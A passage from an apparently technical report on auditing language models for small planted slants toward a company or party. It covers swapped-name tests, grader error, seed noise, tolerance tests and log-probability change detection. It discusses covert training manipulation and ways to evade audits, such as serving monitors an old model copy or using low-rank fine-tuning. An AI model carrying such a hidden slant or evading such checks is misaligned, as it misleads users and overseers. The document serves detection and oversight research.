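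With web search on, the models named and cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the same sector. Brands with ten times as many Google searches got, on average, 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers with web search off and 0.89 more with it on, so web search did not reduce popular brands' advantage. Describing a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible reduced it by about a fifth.

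Popular brands may just be better, so Monaco and colleagues also ran a swapped-name experiment. They gave four models, the original three and DeepSeek V3.2, a question and five product pages to rank. On one page, they either changed only the brand and product names or reworded the text without changing the facts. Over 38,400 rankings, that page came 0.44 positions higher with the real names than with invented ones. Rewording the text made almost no difference. The models ranked even a little-known real brand higher than an invented one, but better-known brands did not do significantly better than lesser-known ones. Whether the models recognised the name seems to have mattered more than how famous the brand was.

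When the researchers replaced every name on the page and asked the models which real brand it belonged to, the models guessed correctly 38% of the time, so an auditor can't assume that replacing names hides a company's identity. How well the models guessed had no clear relationship with the size of the advantage.

A model's preference for a real brand can be extreme when nothing else distinguishes the products. In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), three models chose between one real brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications, and they recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. When there was only one invented brand, the models chose it about half the time once its rating was 0.075 stars higher. To detect an added slant toward the real brand, an auditor would have to give the rival a slightly better rating, because these models already choose the real brand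 100% of the time when specifications are identical.

Since an untouched model may already prefer Company A, the auditor should run the swapped test on an earlier checkpoint too and subtract the result. Suppose one offer is better than the other, and each model sees both versions equally often:

| | Picks A when A has the better offer | Picks A when A has the worse offer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
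| Suspect model | 70% | 38% | 54% |
| Earlier checkpoint | 69% | 37% | 53% |
| Difference | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

The suspect model picked Company A 53% of the time before the suspected training and 54% after it, so the training can account for only 1 percentage point. A model that ignored the names would pick Company A 50% of the time on average, and comparing the suspect model with that figure would overstate the training's effect as 4 points.

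The smaller figure takes many more answers to confirm. If we ignore the reduction from pairing, an auditor needs about 1,200 answers to distinguish 54% from a fixed standard of 50% at the usual 80% power. Distinguishing 54% from the checkpoint's 53% takes about 39,000 answers from each model. Both models must also receive the same prompts. In the brand audit, adding a description of the buyer weakened the preference for popular brands, so an auditor can't simply subtract figures that come from different sets of prompts.

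Political tests swap sides instead of names. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similarly detailed, helpful and well supported. It rated the pairs even-handed 97% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In Anthropic's 2026 version, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about a point of one another, even though Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 differed greatly in how often they mentioned opposing views.

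This score alone can't identify a slant, because it doesn't show which side got the weaker answers. A model that gives Democrats the weaker answer in 3% of pairs and Republicans in another 3% scores the same 94% as one that gives Republicans the weaker answer in 6%. Political positions are also less interchangeable than company names. If the evidence for one policy is stronger, an accurate model may write a better case for it without being biased.

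### A standard of neutrality

The auditor can also compare the model's behaviour with a standard for how a neutral model ought to behave. This comparison can reveal a bias that every available model shares, including one present since pre-training. It does not isolate the cause of the bias, and the result depends heavily on who sets the standard.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses the company's own published rules for how its models should behave. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's models, scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

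- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI found that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models. Highly charged liberal prompts drew more bias from the models than highly charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so a low but nonzero score is not evidence of a slant. An auditor would need to know what the reference answers scored.

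OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. This is some evidence against blatant bias, but not against a slight slant. Most conversations are also not political, which lowers the percentage.

A suspect model could also be compared with public opinion. Röttger and colleagues compared models with American voters on 20 issues, using a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour). The models were closer to Democratic voters on 17 of the issues. On average, they were about 0.3 points from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

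On same-sex marriage, the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, close to Democratic voters (+0.96) and far from Republican ones (−0.24). On the death penalty, the models scored about −0.5 while Democrats were almost evenly divided, so the models' answers would count as biased by either party's standard. The comparison also can't show what caused these scores. The scores on same-sex marriage may result from developers training the models to encourage fairness, without considering either party.

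An even split isn't always neutral either. The 212 issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust, on which almost nobody wants a model to support both sides equally. Monaco and colleagues point out that giving brands equal exposure would help small companies, but favouring established ones may match what customers expect, since well-known brands often have better quality control. If Company A has 70% of the market, recommending it 52% of the time could count as a slant against it.

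The largest instruments differ greatly in how closely they examine each topic:

| Instrument | Size | Topics | Average per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IssueBench | 2.49 million prompts | 212 | 11,748 prompts |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | 1,350 pairs | 150 | 9 pairs |
| OpenAI's political-bias test | About 500 prompts | 100 | 5 prompts |

A test with nine pairs or five prompts per topic can measure a model's general habits but not a slight bias on one subject. IssueBench's neutral prompts, at five answers each, give 19,580 answers per issue, which would be enough to detect a difference of about 1.4 points between two models if the answers were independent. Answers to the same template are not independent, so the real limit may differ, but no other test here has enough prompts per topic to look for a 2-point slant.

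### Errors in the grader

People can't read tens of thousands of answers, so auditors usually have another language model score them. This grader makes mistakes, which matter if they affect one side of the comparison more than the other.

Suppose the grader has to decide whether an answer favours Company A. It wrongly says yes for a fraction e of the answers that don't, and wrongly says no for a fraction f of those that do. Then

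measured rate = e + (1 − e − f) × true rate

With e at 10% and f at 5%, true rates of 50% and 52% become measured rates of 52.5% and 54.2%. The grader overstates both, but subtracting one from the other cancels most of the error and leaves a gap of 1.7 points instead of 2. The auditor can still detect this gap but needs about 13,500 answers per model instead of 9,800.

The grader's errors do not cancel if they depend on a model's style. Suppose the two models favour Company A equally often, but the newer one writes more warmly about every company. If the warmth raises e from 10% to 14% for that model, its measured rate rises from 52.5% to 54.5%, and the auditor finds a 2-point slant that does not exist. Collecting more answers makes the false result look more certain. If the newer model instead adds more caveats, the grader may mistake real recommendations for neutral answers, and the auditor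 may miss a real slant. Style changes like these are common between releases. One example is the near doubling of opposing perspectives in Claude Sonnet.

Graders react differently to presentation, so a model's apparent bias can depend partly on which grader the auditor uses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 re-graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was clearer, better supported or better organised, or when one merely acknowledged that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4.

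On individual pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But agreement does not prove accuracy, because two graders can share a bias. The 8% disagreement with GPT-5 is also four times the size of a 2-point slant. These disagreements are harmless if they fall equally on both sides of the comparison, but the agreement rate alone does not show whether they do.

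A grader can also be biased towards one company or party. If the bias affects the suspect model's scores and a checkpoint's scores equally, comparing the two removes most of its effect. Swapping names within one model does not, because the favoured name gets the higher score in both versions. The problem is worse if the grader comes from the same manipulated family as the suspect model, since it may score slanted answers as normal.

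These errors are less likely when the question is narrow. In the brand audit, a model only had to list the brands in each answer, and a manual check of 30 answers found 96% of the names correct. Judging an answer's political stance is harder. The grader for IssueBench scored 0.77 out of 1 against human labels on a measure that combines precision and recall. The score rose to 0.88 when Röttger and colleagues merged "only" favourable answers with "mostly" favourable ones, and "only" critical answers with "mostly" critical ones. The grader almost never confused support with opposition, so it is accurate enough to establish a model's usual stance.

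For a 2-point difference, an auditor should have people check a random sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them. If the grader's error rates differ between the two samples, the auditor can correct for the difference. The samples have to be large, though. If people label 1,000 answers from each model as not favouring Company A, and the grader misjudges about 10% of them, the difference between its error rates on the two models is still uncertain by about 2.6 points either way, which is more than the 2-point difference being tested.

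## Differences between identical training runs

Clean retrainings differ because the training software uses random numbers to set some of the initial weights and to shuffle the examples. A starting number called the seed determines these choices. The resulting variation, or run-to-run noise, might lead a clean model to recommend Company A 49% of the time with one seed and 51% with another.

### A limit that more answers cannot lower

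Let τ (tau) be the standard deviation, across clean training runs, of the rate at which the models recommend Company A. It refers to each model's true rate, which an auditor would know only after collecting unlimited answers. If the auditor has one suspect model and R clean retrainings, and collects n answers from each, then

variance of the measured gap = τ²(1 + 1/R) + (p(1 − p) ÷ n)(1 + 1/R)

The first term is run-to-run noise and the second is sampling noise. In each bracket, the 1 comes from the suspect model and the 1/R from the average of the retrainings.

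Collecting more answers reduces only the uncertainty from sampling, not the variation between training runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds and measured how much worse it transcribed some accents than others. When the test grew from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the sampling uncertainty fell by a factor of nine, but the standard deviation across seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22.

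The choice of prompts also adds noise, which counts as part of the sampling noise. Arcuschin and colleagues rewrote the applications in their hiring test three times and gave them to the same model with its randomness turned off. The estimated biases varied by an average of 0.64 percentage points. Using more prompts would reduce this variation but not τ.

More retrainings make the baseline more precise, but there is still only one suspect model, and its seed may have tilted it towards Company A by chance. The standard deviation of the gap therefore never falls below τ, and a slant must be at least 2.8τ to be detected with 80% power.

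If τ is 1 percentage point and the auditor can collect unlimited answers, the limits are as follows:

| Clean retrainings | Gap needed for a report, τ known | Gap needed if the retrainings also have to supply τ | Slant detected with 80% power, τ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | Cannot be calculated | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 2.4 points | 15.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 2.3 points | 5.0 points | 3.2 points |
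| 5 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 2.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

The third column is for an estimated τ of 1 point. With only two or three retrainings, that estimate is unreliable, so the auditor needs a much higher threshold.

The 2-point slant toward Company A is smaller than every figure in the last column. An auditor would detect it 52% of the time with unlimited answers and retrainings, and 29% of the time with one retraining.

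An auditor who ignores τ will often mistake real differences between clean models for signs of tampering. Suppose they compare two clean models, using 9,800 answers from each and the usual threshold for sampling noise. If τ is 1 point, they will report a difference 38% of the time instead of 5%. With 980,000 answers from each, they will report one 92% of the time.

Whether this matters depends on the auditor's question. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about one model from claims about the procedure that produced it. To support the second kind, they released 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, each trained with a different seed. If an auditor only wants to know whether the released model recommends Company A more often than the previous version did, they can find out by collecting enough answers from both, and τ is irrelevant.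 The limit of 2.8τ applies when they want to know whether somebody tampered with the training.

If the auditor has the suspect data, they can avoid the limit by training on it again. With S models trained on the suspect data and R on clean data, the run-to-run part of the variance is τ²(1/S + 1/R), which shrinks toward zero as S and R grow. To detect a 2-point slant with 80% power when τ is 1 point, the auditor needs four runs of each kind if τ is known and about six if it isn't. This tests whether the data produces a slant. A dozen training runs are realistic for a short fine-tuning stage but not for the pre-training of a large model. The test also misses tampering that isn't reflected in the data the auditor was given.

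### How large the noise is

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training datasets, they trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed. The scores on a Greek reasoning test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than every difference between datasets that they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions.

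They calculated that a proper comparison would have needed more training runs, each with a different seed, than they had the resources for. Confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. At the 80% power used here for slants, the numbers are about 8 and 30.

These figures are rough because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give it a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Most of the spread comes from one run, which did much worse on logic questions and left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. The figure of 2.8τ also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, which is not true of a process that usually gives 76 and occasionally gives 69.

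This is also a study of accuracy, and other properties of the same models can vary between seeds by very different amounts. The models trained from the three seeds had median written reasoning lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words, and all three almost always reasoned in Greek.

Cognitive biases are closer to a slant, since they affect what a model chooses when no answer is simply correct. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 of them, such as a preference for keeping things as they are. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. For most biases, they compared a model's answers to 1,000 neutral test cases with its answers to 1,000 matching cases that included an element meant to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and positive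 scores mean the bias people usually show.

For the four combinations, the standard deviation across seeds averages 0.10, 0.08, 0.13 and 0.09 over the 32 biases. The average hides large differences, as these scores for OLMo trained on one of the datasets show:

| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Certainty effect | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
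| Status-quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one that is worth more on average. Its score is the difference between two choice rates, so it can be expressed in percentage points. With one training seed, the model was 15 points less likely to choose the target option when a sure outcome was available, and with another it was 16 points more likely. If a preference between companies were this noisy, an auditor could not reliably attribute a slant of less than about 45 points to tampering.

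Itzhak and colleagues describe the variation as moderate. It was only slightly larger than the variation in accuracy on groups of MMLU subjects, and averaging over seeds recovered most of the bias pattern of the original, fully fine-tuned models. But an auditor can't average the suspect model over seeds. The three models' overall MMLU scores were also nearly identical, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the models interchangeable.

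Ginjala and colleagues found a similar contrast in the speech model. On recordings like those in its training data, error rates differed by only 0.04 points across the six seeds, but on a different collection they differed by 8.57 points. The seed that did best on the first set did worst on the second. Chance affects a model's behaviour more where the training data covers that behaviour poorly. Brand preferences may well vary between runs for this reason, since so little of the training data covers them directly.

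More training data can reduce the noise. With 460 hours of speech, the choice of seed affected 23 of 30 fairness measures more than the design change that Ginjala and colleagues were studying did. With 960 hours of more varied speech, it did so for only 6. Training on the 460 hours three times instead of once did not reduce the noise and may have increased it.

Broad changes in a model's character can also depend on the seed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether 12 open models became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. Only 2 did so consistently across seeds.

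The noise also depends on how much of the training the auditor repeats. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) compared versions of RoBERTa, an older model, pre-trained with different seeds. Their gender-bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60. An auditor who retrains from the same pre-trained checkpoint as the suspect model avoids this part of the noise. Itzhak and colleagues likewise found that models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

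Some measures vary much less between runs. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), a measure of bias based on a Llama model's internal activity had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across three fine-tuning runs. An auditor would still need to know how much a slight bias changes that measure.

None of these experiments measured τ for a choice between companies or political parties. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) covers a similar subject. It found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on this political questionnaire, but that the political content of the fine-tuning data made no particular difference. Run-to-run noise could produce that result, but the experiments varied only the datasets, so we can't tell from them whether it did.

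An auditor without the budget to retrain a model might estimate the noise from a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the last few checkpoints of one run (R² = 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). An auditor could therefore measure Company A's recommendation rate at each of the suspect model's final checkpoints and use the spread as a clue to τ. A constant slant would not affect this spread. The correlation shows which measures are noisier, but it doesn't show that the two spreads are equal. The benchmarks also tested knowledge, mathematics and code, not recommendations.

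### Matching the seeds

The auditor could remove the noise by retraining with the suspect model's own seed, if everything else stays the same. *LODESTAR* (2026), a study of question-answering, trained one configuration twice on an identical file, and the scores were 0.5343 and 0.5333, a difference of 0.0010. With different seeds for arranging the training questions, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.0054, more than five times that difference.

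But the auditor has to replace the suspect data, and even small changes seem to bring back most of the noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), small models trained with different initial weights and different data orders had a standard deviation in loss (prediction error) of 0.0082. Varying only the initial weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072, so removing one source of randomness removed only about a tenth of the spread. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reproduced an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the initial weights can make two runs disagree as much as two runs with unrelated seeds, although this depended on the length of training. Replacing a batch of training data is a much larger change than one bit, so matching the seeds would probably help very little.

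### Averaging over many topics

A slant that covers many topics might still be separable from run-to-run noise. Suppose a manipulator has shifted answers on K topics by the same amount in the same direction, while random differences between runs shift answers one way on some topics and the other way on others. Averaging over the topics then leaves the slant intact and cancels most of the noise.

How much of it cancels depends on ρ, the correlation between the noise on one topic and the noise on another:

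variance of the average = τ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ) ÷ K

If the topics are independent, ρ is zero and the noise falls with the square root of K. Otherwise the standard deviation never falls below τ√ρ, however many topics the auditor adds. The table gives the smallest slant that an auditor could detect with 80% power if τ is 1 point on every topic and answers and retrainings are unlimited:

| Topics | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
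|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 2.8 points | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.6 points | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |

This argument depends on the assumption about ρ. The best evidence for independence comes from image recognition. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on the same small pictures and checked whether a network that got one picture wrong was more likely to get others wrong. In one pair of pictures, 36.2% of the networks recognised the first and 60.7% recognised the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would recognise both, and 21.83% did. Over the whole test, a network's result on one picture was almost unrelated to its result on another. The variance in the networks' underlying accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in their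 test scores.

Differences between training runs can also cancel out in a language model's overall accuracy. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa with five random seeds on a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy varied by only about 0.24 points across the five models, although any two of them disagreed on about 5% of the questions.

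However, Jordan found that some networks were consistently better than others when training was unstable, or when the test pictures were of a different kind from the training pictures. Advice on accounting software may be closer to the second of these exceptions than to the standard case. The speech model's accent results were certainly closer to it, since adding thousands of recordings did not reduce the differences between seeds.

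The scores published by Itzhak and colleagues allow a rough check of whether biases themselves vary together across seeds. Over their four combinations of model and data, the typical (root-mean-square) standard deviation of a single bias across seeds was 0.14. For the average of all 32 biases it was 0.03, lower by a factor of 4.3. If the biases varied independently, it would have been lower by a factor of 5.7, so the result corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.04. With that correlation, averaging over a very large number of topics would reduce the smallest detectable slant from 2.8τ to about 0.6τ. Because there were only three seeds per combination, the true correlation could easily be zero or several times higher.

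Those 32 biases are also varied, and there is reason to expect more correlation among related topics. In the study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the bad run did worse at both logic and following instructions. In the speech model, one measure of inequality between accents had a 0.94 correlation with the overall error rate, so a seed that made the model worse in general also made it look less fair. The same measure applied to gender had almost no correlation with the error rate.

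Political opinions are probably the worst case. *Think Again!* (2025) found that models' stances on adoption and surrogacy correlated at about 0.91. It compared different models rather than seeds, so this is only indirect evidence. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* found that training on one survey topic changes answers on others. A seed that happens to push a model left on one issue could likewise push it left on related issues, which would look just like a slant toward one party.

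Averaging therefore works best for a slant that covers unrelated subjects, such as a preference for one conglomerate's software, hotels and kitchen appliances. A slant toward a political party covers many topics, but the noise is probably correlated across them, so averaging removes less of it. The slant toward Company A covers one topic, so the auditor can't average across topics unless the slant has spread to others.

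### Tests that ignore small differences

The usual test asks whether two models differ at all. Since clean retrainings also differ, an auditor may prefer to ask whether the models differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built such a test around betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two models behave differently:

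1. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
2. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. It tries to give high numbers to scores typical of the baseline and low numbers to scores typical of the suspect model.
3. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 plus the baseline's number minus the suspect model's number, then divided by e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
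4. If the wealth reaches 20, the test reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores and the next prompt follows.

If the difference between the models is within the tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop as soon as it is clear. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly would raise the false-alarm rate.

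Suppose the tolerance is zero and the score is 1 when an answer recommends Company A and 0 when it doesn't. The best bet against the 2-point slant raises the gambler's wealth by 4% whenever only the suspect model recommends Company A, and lowers it by 4% whenever only the baseline does. If the two models' answers are independent, the first happens in 26% of pairs and the second in 24%. Wealth then grows by about 0.04% per pair, so it takes about 7,500 pairs on average to reach 20. A real test would need more pairs, because the network has to learn the bet.

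Richter and colleagues detected larger changes with far fewer prompts. They fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each, and tested for any change in toxicity. With up to 2,000 prompts, they detected a change almost 80% of the time even in the versions closest to the original, and they needed fewer prompts for the more toxic versions. When they compared a model with itself, the test falsely reported a change less than 5% of the time.

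They then allowed a tolerance, which in one experiment was the difference between a Llama model's translations with and without worked examples in the prompt. Aya, a multilingual model, scored 0.297 on a standard measure of translation quality, against 0.168 for Llama, and the test nearly always detected the difference within 100 prompts. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama on five sets of unrelated tasks, all of which made it more toxic. The test detected all five versions every time at the lowest tolerances, and less often as the tolerance approached the size of the change.

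Richter and colleagues say that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. It would also be poor at detecting a slight slant. Their results are for changes much larger than two points, and the tolerance makes small changes very hard to detect. For a yes-or-no score, allowing a 1-point difference in rates requires a tolerance of about 0.01, which loses the gambler about 1% of their wealth on every pair. The 2-point slant gains them only 0.04%. Under the same assumptions as before, a slant would have to exceed about 10 points for the gains to outweigh this loss. The proof that the test eventually detects any change beyond the tolerance assumes that the gains do outweigh it.

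An auditor who knows what to count can handle a tolerance better with an ordinary test that uses a fixed number of answers. The auditor reports a slant only if the gap exceeds the tolerance by more than sampling noise can explain, so the number of answers needed depends on how far the slant exceeds the tolerance. In a one-sided test, detecting a 2-point slant takes about 7,700 answers per model with no tolerance, 31,000 with a tolerance of 1 point, and 3.1 million with a tolerance of 1.9 points.

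The cost is much higher when the auditor is looking for any kind of difference. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out how many samples it takes to tell whether two distributions over n possible outcomes are within a distance ε₁ of each other or at least ε₂ apart. If the test does not have to tolerate any difference, the number grows roughly as the larger of

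√n ÷ ε₂² and n^(2/3) ÷ ε₂^(4/3)

Tolerating differences up to ε₁ adds a term of at least

(n ÷ log n) × the larger of ε₁/ε₂² and (ε₁/ε₂²)²

With a tolerance, the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to n, rather than as √n or n^(2/3). With a million possible answers, ε₂ at 0.02 and ε₁ at 0.01, the first formula gives about 2.5 million samples and the second adds about 45 million. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so only the rough ratio is meaningful. Free text has far more than a million possible answers, so an auditor who wants a tolerance has to sort the answers into a few categories first, which means deciding what to look for.

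Even with unlimited answers, the auditor has to choose a tolerance. If τ is 1 point and the baseline is a single clean retraining, the auditor must set the tolerance at about 2.8 points for 95% of clean models to pass. A model with the 2-point slant then passes 71% of the time. Lowering the tolerance to 1 point would flag 78% of models with that slant, but also 48% of clean ones.

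## What token probabilities and weights add

The sample sizes given so far assume that the auditor counts answers. An auditor who can read a model's token probabilities doesn't have to estimate them from thousands of answers.

### Reading a forced choice

Suppose the auditor describes two accounting packages, labels them A and B, and tells the model to reply with one letter. If the service returns the probability of each letter, one request to each model shows that the suspect model would choose A 52% of the time on this prompt and the untouched model 50% of the time. Detecting that difference by sampling takes about 9,800 answers from each model.

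In Miller's formula for the number of questions, reading probabilities removes both terms for the randomness of the answers and leaves only ω², the variation from question to question:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² ω² ÷ δ²

If the slant averages 2 points with a standard deviation of 5 points across prompts, the auditor needs about 50 prompts, or nearly 800 if the standard deviation is 20 points.

How much this reduces the number of prompts needed depends on how closely the baseline model's probabilities correlate with the suspect model's. In Miller's example, two models' probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 across questions. Detecting a 2-point slant between them would take about 1,600 prompts. An earlier checkpoint of the suspect model would probably correlate with it far more closely than another developer's model would. With a correlation of 0.99, about 33 prompts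 would be enough.

Miller advises against removing randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero. An auditor who can't see probabilities could miss a slant this way, because the model would always give the more likely letter. If it chose Company A 60% of the time before the suspected training and 62% afterwards, at temperature zero it would answer "A" every time in both cases.

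Token probabilities are less informative for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is itself randomly sampled, and it has often settled the choice before the model gives its answer letter. The probability of "A" is then close to 0 or 1 and reveals little more than the letter itself. A forced choice can also give a different result from ordinary conversation, as Feng and colleagues found with favourite animals.

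Precise readings don't reduce the variation between training runs either. An auditor may know that the suspect model's rate is exactly 52% and still be unable to tell whether tampering or the random seed raised it from 50%.

### Log-probability tracking

Token probabilities can also show whether a model has changed at all, even if the auditor has no idea what to ask about. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test for this that needs only one token of output per request:

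1. Send the single letter "x" to both versions of the model ten times each, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest first tokens.
2. Average each token's log-probability over the ten replies from each version. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest log-probability in that reply.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
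4. Pool the 20 replies, split them at random into two groups of ten, and compute S again. After many such splits, the p-value is the share in which S is at least as large as the original.

The repeats are necessary because rounding and differences in hardware make log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same.

The letter "x" works as a prompt even though it has nothing to do with accounting software. This is because fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, which slightly alters its response to almost any prompt. Longer prompts performed only about 1% better.

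To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some versions on 1 to 512 real conversations, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared three methods by AUC, the probability that a comparison of the original with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

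| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from MMLU | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the top two methods, tracking and the algebra test, overlap widely, so the overall scores are weak evidence that tracking is more accurate. But tracking was better at detecting very small changes. It could reliably detect the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, while the algebra test could do so only when a sixteenth were removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were.

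Log-probability tracking could detect even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. All three methods struggled with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step.

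This may not give an insider a safe way to plant a slant. Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same very low learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually choose a much higher rate for LoRA. Training strong enough to shift recommendations by two points might move the weights much further than the LoRA training in this benchmark did.

More seriously, the test, like Model Equality Testing, can't distinguish a slant from a legitimate update. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Tracking also can't detect a slant that was already present when monitoring began.

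Access is another obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log-probabilities. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with an old copy of the model, although being caught would badly damage its reputation.

### Border inputs

An auditor who chooses the right prompts can detect small changes from replies alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely.

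The method depends on how temperature works. A model gives each token a score, called a logit, and the software divides the logits by the temperature T before it converts them into probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention and the first one's logit is higher by g, its probability is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g/T))

If the tokens are tied, g is zero and p is 50% at any temperature. Suppose retraining then raises g to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 50.25%, and an auditor would need more than 600,000 answers per model to detect the change. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises to 73%. At 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough.

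Chauvin and colleagues also worked out the limit for any test of this kind. Suppose an auditor who knows the original probabilities collects n answers, and retraining has moved the weights by a distance of s/√n. For large n, the best possible test misses the change with probability

Φ(z_α − s × SNR)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z_α is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the size of the change's effect on the output probabilities relative to the randomness of the answers. The test detects the change 80% of the time when s × SNR is about 2.49.

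The smallest detectable change is therefore of order 1/√n. The best test will usually miss a change much smaller than that and will almost certainly detect one much larger.

The prompt and the temperature determine the signal-to-noise ratio. For a choice between two tokens,

SNR² = c² p(1 − p) ÷ T²

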